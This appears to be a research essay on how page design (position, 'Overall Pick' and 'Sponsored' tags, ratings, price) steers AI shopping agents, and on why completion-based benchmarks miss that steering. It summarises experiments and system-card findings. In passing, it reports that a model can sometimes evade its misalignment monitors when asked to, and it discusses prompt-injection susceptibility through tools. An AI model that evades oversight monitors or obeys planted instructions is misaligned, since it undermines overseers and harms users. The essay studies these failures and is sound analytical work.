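Other marketing scholars disputed what this meant. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising, partly because consumers differ and use ratings differently, and questioned whether it mattered. Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, argued that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality and that only a small minority of shoppers consult Consumer Reports. De Langhe and colleagues replied in *Star wars* (2016) that their critics had misunderstood their goals.

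The critics' case is stronger for some products than for others. Headphone owners know whether their headphones are comfortable, which a laboratory score may leave out. Most smoke alarm owners never find out how well their alarm detects a fire, so their ratings can't contain much information about its detection ability. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes a 2025 study in which expensive products tended to get harsher ratings, roughly the opposite of what De Langhe and colleagues found. An agent therefore can't fix the problem with a simple correction for price.

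Even so, 57% is better than 50%, and the case against calling agents biased rests on that difference. Suppose an agent must choose between two air filters that differ only in their ratings. If it always buys the higher-rated one, it gets the better filter 57% of the time. If it follows the rating in only 57% of its choices, in proportion to the strength of the evidence, it gets the better filter 0.57² + 0.43² ≈ 51% of the time. The agent should therefore follow the rating in every purchase, even though the rating is a weak cue. By the same reasoning, a badge that is right 51% of the time can justify raising a product's share from 50% to 100%. A steering effect of 50 points is therefore compatible with sensible choices when nothing else separates the options, so the size of the effect alone doesn't measure bias.

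This defence fails when the options differ in other ways. Suppose the better filter is worth $20 more to the user than the worse one. Choosing the higher-rated filter raises the chance of getting the better one from 43% to 57%, so the rating is worth 0.14 × $20 = $2.80. An agent that pays $10 extra for the higher rating has given it far too much weight. These figures are illustrative, because 57% is an average over many categories and ignores the size of the rating gap and the number of reviews. But they suggest a better test of bias, which is to raise the price of the favoured option and see how much extra the agent will pay for the cue.

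People differ in how much they value a better filter, so researchers can rarely say exactly how much a particular user should value a cue, but some errors are easier to identify.

### When following a cue is an error

The clearest case is a cue that carries no information, such as a position assigned at random. If an agent buys stapler A when A comes first and stapler B when B comes first, the order decided the purchase. That is harmless if the staplers are equally good, but if A is better, the agent bought the worse one in one of the two runs. Not being told that the order was random only partly excuses the agent. Many real sites put a result at the top for a reason, but in Cherep and colleagues' experiments some models favoured the first product they viewed and others favoured the second, and these habits can't both be sound inferences about the same shop.

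A false cue can mislead even a careful agent. If a shop invents a "best seller" badge and nothing on the page contradicts it, the user gets a worse product, but the fault lies mainly with the shop. The agent shares the blame when it had reason for doubt. For example, one of the inserted sentences was that more than 50,000 customers had bought the product, which should have looked suspicious on the page of the Bluetooth headset described earlier, which had two reviews. An experiment that scores only the final purchase can't distinguish an agent that had no warning from one that ignored a warning, so researchers have to control what contrary evidence the page contains.

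Following a cue against the user's stated wishes is also an error, and an evaluator can spot it without knowing which product is better. When Cherep and colleagues told some agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the expert cues almost disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that agents use such cues as a stand-in for preferences they haven't been given. But such an instruction only helps users who think to give it. The agents also gave stated preferences too much weight, and a single one tended to override everything else. A user who mentions a tight budget probably still wouldn't want a much worse stapler to save ten cents.

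## What existing agent evaluations measure, and the argument that they miss how agents choose

If a user tells an agent that they distrust experts and the agent chooses the experts' pick anyway, the user has a fair complaint, but most tests of agents would miss it. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The main result is usually the task success rate, the share of attempts whose outcome meets a condition the benchmark's designers set in advance. How much this rate shows about an agent's choices depends on that condition.

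### How benchmarks score an attempt

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an imitation shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Crowd workers each saw a product and wrote a request for it, and the agent had to buy something that fitted the request. One worker asked for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have "puffy soles" and cost less than $90. A program then scored the purchase from 0 to 1:

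r = t × (a + o + c) / (A + O + 1)

A is the number of attributes in the request, and a is how many of them the purchased product has. O and o are the same counts for options such as colour or size. The term c is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The factor t lowers the score when the agent buys an obviously different type of product, because products as different as butter and plant-based meat can share an attribute such as "cruelty-free". The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so a $95 pair that fails only the price limit scores 3/4. An attempt counts as a success only if r = 1.

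Suppose the shop has two pairs of sneakers that fully match the request, one at $45 and one at $85. Buying either pair scores 1. Yao and colleagues point out that many products would satisfy "I want a red shirt", even though the worker who wrote such a request was looking at one particular shirt. It would be unfair to fail an agent for buying a different red shirt, but the score also leaves out the $40 price difference between the two pairs of sneakers.

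WebShop also tested a simple rule that types the whole request into the search box and buys the first result. The rule succeeded 9.6% of the time, compared with 29% for the best model and 59% for skilled human shoppers. A success rate can identify an agent that always buys the first result when that result is usually wrong, but if most of the results qualify, the same agent gets a high score.

WebArena, the set of copied websites that Cherep and colleagues later adapted for their experiments, has 812 tasks. For tasks that ask a question, Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes using a language model to decide whether "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" mean the same thing. For tasks that change something, a program checked the site's pages or database for the change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "Is the price less than $50?"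 as an example of a condition that such a program can check, and a $12 lamp and a $49 lamp would both pass. When WebArena came out in 2023, the best agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to a whole desktop computer. It has 369 tasks, each with its own checking script. One script checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent earns the point by recognising this. The best agent at the time succeeded on 12.24% of tasks, compared with 72.36% for people.

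Checking the outcome was an improvement on some older tests, which compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration. Xie and colleagues complained that this comparison "wrongfully penalizes alternative correct solutions". Benchmark designers wanted to stop penalizing those solutions, and the obvious way was to give every acceptable answer the same mark.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. The agents talk to simulated customers, each played by a language model following a script, and change orders or flights in a database. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money. The return saves $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64, so only one final state of the database is right. The agent must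 produce that state and tell her both figures.

The designers deliberately removed open choices from these tasks. If a script didn't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick different ones in different runs, and the correct database would change. Yao and colleagues therefore kept running and rewriting each script until they were sure it was unambiguous. This made scoring quick and objective, but it also removed the cases in which the agent has to decide for the customer.

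τ-bench also measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that succeeds in nine trials out of ten has an estimated pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others.

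Software evaluations usually check whether the finished program passes a set of tests. SWE-bench does this with 2,294 real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Two repairs can both pass even if one adds an outside library that the programmer must then maintain for years.

Scores have risen a great deal since these benchmarks appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is a successor to the 2024 benchmark, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 72.36% that people scored on the original. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of coding agents, Astra scored 74.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%, according to Fast Company Middle East.

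### Newer designs

Some recent benchmarks measure more than completion. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score 300 tasks with the formula

score = s_safety × (α · s_completion + β · s_robustness)

where α and β are weights that add up to 1. Because safety multiplies the rest, an agent that takes a forbidden action gets zero however well it finishes the job. Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later gets to work. The researchers make tools fail at random by returning error codes or responding a few seconds late.

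These additions reveal problems that a completion score would miss. A language-model judge given the full transcript and the grading rules missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that Ye and colleagues found by checking logs automatically. Three models also became less reliable when their tools failed more often. The share of tasks they completed at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share they completed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points.

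But the formula has no term for how an agent chooses between acceptable options. The researchers state that robustness covers only faults in communicating with tools. They build other problems, such as stale data or ambiguous instructions, into the tasks and score how agents handle them under completion or safety. For their main results, they set the tool failure rate to zero, so every model gets full marks for robustness.

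*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring choices. It had 18 models perform 86 everyday tasks three times each and labelled each model's approach on 23 scales. When a user wanted to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. Both responses can be useful, so a success rate would not distinguish them. The differences were stable enough that profiles built from separate sets of tasks still identified the models. The models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched the observed behaviour on only about half of the scales, so asking an agent about its habits is less reliable than observing its behaviour.

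Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without telling the user what they had assumed, while most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions. This matters for open choices because a shopper whose agent silently assumes that price doesn't matter has little chance to correct it. Song and colleagues didn't vary how options were presented, so their profiles describe what an agent tends to do but can't show whether a badge or a ranking caused that behavior.

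*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 92,125 questions about decisions, such as whether a message is phishing or which action an agent should take next. Its multiple-choice questions each have exactly one correct answer, which suits identifying phishing but excludes open choices, such as choosing among staplers.

### What developers publish at release

Companies announce new models mainly by describing what they can do. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) opens with software migrations, three working electronic devices, two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Developers publish more detailed results in system cards, which are long reports on how they tested a model.

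In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises its agentic safety tests under three topics: malicious use of agents for coding and computer work, influence operations that agents run by themselves, and resistance to prompt injection. The summary for Claude Opus 5 lists the same topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the agent tests in the newest card under the headings of malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection.

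In all of these tests, the danger comes from a malicious user or an attacker who plants instructions, so they don't cover a shop that puts a "best seller" badge on a stapler. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on bias, but its headings concern political even-handedness, elections and a standard test of social bias. In an earlier card, Anthropic used WebArena to test ability and put attacks on agents in a separate chapter. An agent that completes the purchase and obeys no attacker can do well in both chapters, regardless of why it chose one stapler over another.

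None of the listed topics is a test of ordinary cues such as badges or rankings. Anthropic may still run one, since a broader evaluation could include some of these cues and companies don't publish everything they test. But a reader who relies on the headline results learns nothing about their effects.

OpenAI's safety reporting on its agents also concentrates on misconduct and attacks. In its summary of GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI describes monitoring the model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools, and warns that the model can sometimes evade those monitors when asked to. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limits to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a warning that applies well beyond misconduct.

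Official testing requirements for ordinary cues, such as rankings, labels and defaults, are probably some way off, because shared tests don't yet exist even for outright attacks. Anthropic writes that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they tell users when they are uncertain. Companies test their own agents with their own methods, and nobody verifies the results independently. Anthropic would like NIST, the US standards agency, to maintain common benchmarks for both, but it doesn't ask for one on ordinary cues.

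### The argument, premise by premise

Cherep and colleagues complain that evaluations usually reduce success to a completion rate, while real agents decide in environments "engineered to shape choice, not just enable it". Allouah and colleagues also observe that most benchmarks score a task from end to end and don't isolate the moment of choice. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A success score counts every acceptable outcome alike.
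2. Benchmarks usually keep the page fixed.
3. Deployed agents meet pages that vary, and interested parties design many of them.
4. Agents' choices respond to that design.

If all four hold, a high success score tells us little about how easily a page can steer an agent.

**Pass-or-fail scores treat all acceptable outcomes alike by definition.** Partial credit doesn't change this. WebShop's formula, for example, measures how far a purchase falls short of the request, so every purchase that meets the request gets 1. Some newer metrics rank outcomes that would all pass. In Claw-Eval, a language model judges the quality of written work, so two adequate reports can get different marks. Lassiter and Bent describe a "Tool Dexterity Index" that gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. But such metrics require someone to know which option is better. This is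 often possible for tools, but much harder for a product such as a stapler when the user has stated no preference.

Benchmarks with one right answer per task, such as τ-bench, trivially satisfy this premise. If a cue drew an agent away from the right answer, the agent's score would drop, so the way these benchmarks count acceptable outcomes can't hide the steering. But the drop would appear only if someone added the cue to the task.

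**The page stays fixed.** Designers do this so that two agents face the same test. Zhou and colleagues hosted WebArena's websites themselves, partly to avoid "unpredictable content modifications" on live ones, and provide scripts that reset each site to the same starting state. WebShop's search engine always returns the same results for the same query, and OSWorld restores a saved snapshot of the whole machine. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a later release of WebArena that goes further, with audited answers and version-controlled data. WebChoreArena, which *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes as an extension with longer and more tedious chores, keeps the original websites.

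Some benchmarks do use live or changing environments. OSWorld has a few tasks about live information, such as a researcher's citation count, and its scripts look up the current value when they score the answer. WebShop also tested its agents on the real Amazon and eBay. In some of System1-Arena's games and driving tasks, the world keeps moving while the model generates its response, whereas most benchmarks pause it. These features make the tests more realistic, but none of them assigns a badge or a position at random, so they don't show what caused a choice either.

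Even if researchers recorded every purchase, they could not measure a steering effect with a fixed page. They would need to compare purchases made with the cue and without it, and a fixed page provides only one of those conditions.

**Real pages vary, and interested parties design them.** Shops sell advertising and decide what appears first. Many pages that agents read for advice also have commercial interests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an article about attacks on agents, carries a notice that affiliate links and sponsorships "might affect product placement on our site". Such arrangements are common, and TechRepublic discloses its own, but they can still affect what an agent finds when it reads the site for product recommendations.

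The premise is weaker for other work. A programmer's agent that edits the company's own code mostly reads text written by colleagues, who rarely profit from its choices. It reads text by people who do stand to profit when it looks for an outside library or compares paid services. Since most of what agents do today is software work, the premise may apply to only a minority of their tasks, though it may apply to nearly all of their shopping tasks.

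**Choices respond to the design.** Only experiments can establish this, and later sections describe them. Success scores don't measure whether badges and rankings steer agents' choices, but that omission matters only if agents respond to them.

### Why a perfect score can hide any amount of steering

Let Q be the set of acceptable options, and let p(i | c) be the probability that an agent picks option i when the page presents the options in way c. The success rate is the total probability of picking something acceptable:

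S(c) = Σ p(i | c), summed over every i in Q

Now change the presentation from c to c′, perhaps by moving a badge. The steering effect on option i is

Δᵢ = p(i | c′) − p(i | c)

Adding up these effects over the acceptable options gives the change in the success rate:

Σ Δᵢ = S(c′) − S(c)

If every option is acceptable and the agent always buys something, the success rate S is 100% under both presentations, so the effects on the individual staplers must add up to zero. Each effect can still be anywhere from −100 to +100 points without changing S.

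If four staplers, A to D, all meet the user's request, one agent might pick each a quarter of the time, regardless of position. Another might always pick whichever comes first. A third might always pick A, wherever it appears, perhaps because of its rating.

| Agent | Success rate | Buys A when A is first | Buys A when A is last | Effect of moving A from last to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores position, no favourite | 100% | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
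| Always takes the first | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Always buys A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

All three agents succeed every time, so their success rates and pass^8 scores are perfect, and repeating the task doesn't separate them. Recording the purchases helps only a little if A is always listed first, because the second and third agents then behave identically. Shuffling the staplers isn't enough either, because if each comes first equally often, the second agent buys each one a quarter of the time overall, just as the first agent does. Telling those two apart requires comparing each purchase with the order on the page at the time.

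A more refined score wouldn't solve this if the page stays fixed. For some questions, Chen and colleagues use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the spread of answers that people gave. Suppose a benchmark's designers decided that the ideal was an even spread over the four staplers. An agent with no favourite would get a perfect score of 0. An agent that always takes the first stapler would score (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, but so would an agent that always buys stapler A, wherever it appears on the page. The score would penalise both agents for having a favourite, whatever the reason for it.

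The derivation also shows that a success rate can detect steering from right answers to wrong ones, provided that someone varies the cue, but not steering among right answers. Suppose the shop adds a fifth stapler that costs $12, over the user's $10 limit, and gives it a badge. If the badge shifts 10% of purchases from the acceptable staplers to this one, the success rate falls from 100% to 90%. If the badge is instead on an acceptable $9 stapler and shifts the same 10% from the other three, the rate stays at 100%. How much steering the success rate misses depends on how many of an agent's real tasks have several acceptable answers, which no usage study has measured.

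### Do robustness and injection tests already cover this?

Someone might reply that developers already test whether web pages can mislead their agents, and that an agent that resists attacks well should have no trouble with a badge. This is partly right, because both problems involve text from an outsider, and an agent that checks who wrote a sentence and why would probably handle both better. A fake endorsement is also fairly similar to a planted instruction.

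Prompt-injection tests count how often an agent follows an attacker's instructions. They don't measure whether an agent picks a stapler because it is listed first, since its position on the page isn't an instruction the agent could refuse. Resistance to one kind of injection doesn't fully carry over to another. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fell for attacks made directly in the chat but did so more often when they came through tools or outside content. It would be surprising if resistance to attacks carried over more easily to ordinary sales talk.

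Robustness, as Claw-Eval defines it, has even less to do with how an agent chooses. Suppose a shop's server returns an error, and the agent waits, tries again and gets the page. It earns full marks for robustness even if it then buys the first stapler on the list without comparing it with the others.

These results would be evidence about steering if someone showed that agents that score well on the evaluations also respond less to rankings and badges. That would require testing the same set of models on the evaluations and on their response to rankings and badges.

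### Does it matter which acceptable option an agent picks?

A tougher objection is that the user got what they asked for. If four staplers all meet the request, a benchmark is right to give full marks for any of them. This is correct for one user when the four staplers are equally good and cost the same.

"Acceptable" means only that the purchase passed the benchmark's check. Staplers at $5 and $9 both satisfy a request for one under $10, but most people would prefer the $5 one if both work equally well. In WebShop, the price limit in a request was always higher than the price of the product the request was based on, so a purchase could cost more than that product and still receive a full score.

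These losses are small for each person, but they add up. Suppose a million people ask for a stapler under $10, and the shop has four equally good ones at $5, $6, $8 and $9. An agent that ignores position spends $7 on average. If the shop lists the $9 stapler first, an agent that always takes the first option spends $9. Its users pay $2 million more in total, although every purchase counts as a success.

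Sellers have more at stake than buyers do. The maker of the $9 stapler sells 250,000 staplers with the agent that ignores position and a million with the other agent. With that second agent, the other three makers sell nothing, although any of their staplers would have satisfied the request. This would happen even if all four staplers cost the same and no buyer lost money. Whoever controls the order of the page can then charge for the top position, and makers may do better by paying for it than by improving their staplers.

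Human shoppers are also drawn to the top of a page, some more strongly than others. Agents that run on the same model share its habits, so their users' purchases can concentrate on the same few products. Allouah and colleagues found that agents never chose certain stapler brands, including Amazon Basics and Arrow. The experiment shuffled the products' positions, so page order doesn't explain this. The result shows how uneven demand can become when a few models choose among ordinary products, and measuring only the agents' success rate would have missed that too.

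These sums are mostly hypothetical for now because agents complete a tiny share of purchases, but AI advice already influences much more spending.

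## Position, labels, price and ratings in shopping experiments

To test whether page design changes what agents buy, researchers need a shop page they can rearrange. Cherep and colleagues rewrite existing websites as the agent reads them, while Allouah and colleagues built their own shop, ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), the page of eight products described earlier.

In each run, software opens the shop, searches for a type of product, takes a screenshot of the results and sends it to the model with a generic prompt to buy what would suit a typical person. Before choosing, the model must explain its criteria, how each product did on them and what it assumed about the user. Its only tool adds a product to the cart, and the run ends when the model calls it.

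The shop sells fitness watches, phone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines, all copied from Amazon. The researchers shuffled the products, changed their prices and multiplied their review counts by a random factor. They also moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a stapler rated 4.5 could be shown with a rating from 4.1 to 4.9. One to four products got a "Sponsored" tag, one of the others got "Overall Pick", and another got a scarcity tag saying only a few remained.

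The researchers tested every model on 500 versions of the page in each of eight categories, for a total of 4,000 pages per model. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, because the researchers expected shopping services to avoid the delay.

The study first appeared in August 2025. The figures below come from the October version, which includes repeat runs from late September. Allouah and colleagues revised it again in December and put "Model Dependence" in the subtitle, which fits because the results vary by model.

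### From purchases to probabilities

Almost everything on the page varies at once, so the researchers summarise the purchases with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how someone chooses from a list. It gives each product j a score:

Vⱼ = θⱼ + β_row + β_column + β_badge + β_price · ln(priceⱼ) + β_rating · ratingⱼ + β_reviews · ln(reviewsⱼ)

The term θⱼ covers whatever stays the same about the product, such as its brand and photograph. Each β is a coefficient estimated from the purchases, and β_badge counts only if the product has the badge. The probability that the agent buys product j is then

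P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Raising every score by the same amount changes nothing, since only the differences matter.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds a coefficient of 1.060 to a product's score. This multiplies the product's odds (the probability that the agent buys it, divided by the probability that it doesn't) by exp(1.060), or about 2.89. Suppose the agent buys a certain stapler 10% of the time when it has no badge. The badge raises the stapler's odds from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.321, which makes the new probability 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%. The steering effect is about 14 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the new probability could plausibly be from 22% to 27%.

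The number of percentage points that the same coefficient adds depends on the product's starting share. A product at 50% would rise to 74%, while one at 1% would rise only to about 3%. "The badge adds 14 points" is therefore incomplete without the starting share.

A coefficient also converts into money. If a shop multiplies a product's price by λ, the score changes by β_price · ln λ. The price rise that exactly cancels the benefit of some feature satisfies β_price · ln λ + β_feature = 0, so

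λ = exp(−β_feature / β_price)

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the price coefficient is −1.623. That gives λ = exp(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.13. By this estimate, the agent is as likely to buy a $21 stapler in the top row as the same stapler at $10 in the bottom row.

Allouah and colleagues worked out such price equivalents for six features. A positive figure is the price rise that would cancel the feature's benefit, and a negative one is the price cut that would make up for its harm.

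| Model | Top row instead of bottom row | "Overall Pick" tag | Rating higher by 0.1 | Twice as many reviews | "Sponsored" tag | Scarcity tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +112.6% | +92.2% | +35.4% | +19.4% | −8.0% | −4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | +91.2% | +64.5% | +67.3% | +37.4% | −14.3% | −6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +17.0% | +137.8% | +27.9% | +17.2% | −11.3% | −14.5% |

The largest figures rest on little data, because the random price changes doubled a product's price only about once in a hundred times. Randomisation shows that the top row and the badge caused extra purchases, but the claim that they offset a doubling of the price also depends on the logit model correctly describing how price affects choices.

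### Each model has its own best spot

If eight products were alike in everything except their place on the page, and place didn't matter, each would sell 12.5% of the time. Putting the estimated coefficients into the choice formula gives quite different shares, rounded here to whole percentages:

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
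| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models choose products in the top row more often than those lower down. According to Columbia Business School's summary, GPT-4.1 tends to choose products on the left of that row, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. If a shop put its most profitable stapler in the top left corner, 37% of GPT-4.1 agents would buy it but only 11% of Claude agents would, slightly less than if choices were spread evenly across positions.

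Comparing the effect of position with that of ratings is safer than comparing it with that of prices, because the comparison stays within the range that the experiment covered. Dividing the top-row coefficient by the rating coefficient shows that being in the top row has the same effect as about 0.25 extra stars for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude would be as likely to choose a stapler with 4.4 stars in the top row as the same stapler with 4.65 stars in the bottom row. The researchers assigned positions at random, and 0.25 stars is a large difference on a site where most products have between 4 and 5.

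### Endorsements help and advertising hurts

The "Overall Pick" tag raises a product's share from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" tag lowers it from 10% to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.9%, respectively. The scarcity tag, which warns that stock is low, has no clear effect with the first two models and somewhat lowers the product's share with Gemini.

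Allouah and colleagues interpret this as agents discounting advertisements and trusting the platform's endorsement. That plausibly explains why the models respond in opposite directions to two small labels, and in a real shop the endorsement might deserve some trust. But the experiment gave the endorsement tag to good and bad products alike, and the agents had nothing on the page to check it against, so the result doesn't show whether they were making a sensible inference or habitually picking whatever looks recommended.

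The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag is measured between products in the same position, but sellers usually pay for a better position along with the tag. Adding the coefficients for the tag and the position gives the combined effect. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that gains the tag and moves from the bottom row to the top goes from a 10% chance of being chosen to about 25%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it goes from 10% to less than 11%.

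### When one option is plainly best

Up to this point, nobody could say that a particular purchase was wrong. Allouah and colleagues also ran tests in which all eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. An agent that chose at random would fail 87.5% of the time. These are the actual failure rates:

| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
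|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product about four times as often as its predecessor. Missing a 1% discount on a $10 stapler costs the user only ten cents. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made a more serious error in a third of its purchases, missing a 10% discount on an identical product.

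The models' written explanations give some idea of what went wrong. Sometimes the model described all eight products as the same, apparently because it had missed the difference in the screenshot. Sometimes it named the cheapest product and then bought another without giving a reason. In other cases it gave a poor reason, either that it preferred the "standard" price or that it supposed the lower one was a display error. These explanations may not reveal what produced the choice, but the poor reasons at least show that the model had read the price correctly.

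The same tests cast doubt on the price equivalents. If a top-row place were always worth a doubling of the price to Claude Sonnet 4, a 1% discount would hardly matter. The choice formula predicts that Claude would buy the discounted product about 27% of the time even in the position Claude favours most, but in the test Claude bought it 99.5% of the time. The agents probably compare prices closely when nothing else differs, and much more loosely when brands, ratings and review counts all vary. A price equivalent from ACES therefore describes how an agent chooses among products that differ in several ways, and should not be treated as a fixed exchange rate.

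Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured price equivalents more directly. They showed a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines that matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price equivalent. Extrapolation is needed only if the sentence is worth more than 26%.

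Over 113,472 trials with seven models, this method distinguished cues that looked the same in a simple count of choices. Six of the tested conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The phrasing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", tested against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", won fewer choices at equal prices than a scarcity claim did but supported a larger price premium.

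Those premiums are far below the 65% to 138% that ACES reports for an "Overall Pick" tag. The cues differ (a seller's sentence versus a platform's badge), and so do most of the models. But the gap is also consistent with price mattering more when the products match. This is mildly reassuring for users choosing between near-identical goods, but less so for ordinary shopping, where products differ in many ways.

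As described earlier, an agent that always takes the first product seems to have no preference when its choices are averaged over positions. Buecheler and colleagues also guarded against this by leaving Llama-3.1-8B out of their comparisons between models, because its choices depended so much on position.

### Plain text, and telling the agent to ignore position

To check whether position effects in screenshots came from the way models process images, Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with the ranked list of structured data described earlier, without pictures or columns. The effects persisted. For eight otherwise identical products, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that it would choose the first 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also preferred the first place. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to prefer the third, but its results are less certain because it was slow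 and they ran it only 100 times per category.

Badges mattered even more in the list than on the page. "Overall Pick" raised a product's selection rate from 10% to 58.4% with Claude, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini. "Sponsored" cut it from 10% to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. Badges may matter more in the list because each tag has its own field, as prominent as the price, while a screenshot shows the tag as a few small words beside a photograph. A company that replaces its web page with a feed for agents may therefore, intentionally or not, give its own endorsements more influence.

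The obvious remedy is to tell the agent not to do it. The researchers added an instruction that began "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and told the model to judge by the description, price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". They report that this did not remove the position effects. With eight identical products on the page, the top row's combined share would be:

| Model | Usual prompt | Told to ignore position |
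|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% |

An agent that ignored position would choose from the top row 50% of the time. The instruction probably helped Claude a little. Allouah and colleagues call the change statistically insignificant, but the fall in Claude's top-row coefficient is about three times the standard error that their estimates imply. The instruction had more effect on the models' preference for the badge. In the text list, the coefficient for "Overall Pick" fell from 2.538 to 1.481 with Claude and from 2.421 to 1.188 with GPT-4.1, while Claude's preference for the first position barely changed. The words "perhaps tags" may have led the models to give tags less weight.

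Telling the agent something about the user worked much better. In a third version, the researchers kept the instruction about position and added "The user is price sensitive." Claude's price coefficient went from −1.740 to −5.644 and GPT-4.1's from −1.586 to −9.243. The "Overall Pick" effect nearly disappeared for both. Both still favored the top row, but the price equivalent of a place there dropped from about 105% to 11% for Claude and from 97% to 7% for GPT-4.1.

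However, the same sentence also more than halved the weight that Claude gave to ratings. Cherep and colleagues found that a single stated preference tended to override the others, so someone who mentions a budget may end up with an agent that gives much less weight to quality. Even so, a user who wants to weaken the influence of badges and page order would do better to state a real preference than to warn the agent about bias.

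### Concentrated demand and model updates

To see which products would sell if agents did all the shopping, Allouah and colleagues ran each category another 1,000 times, changing only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit Inspire watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. Some products, such as the two stapler brands mentioned earlier, never sold.

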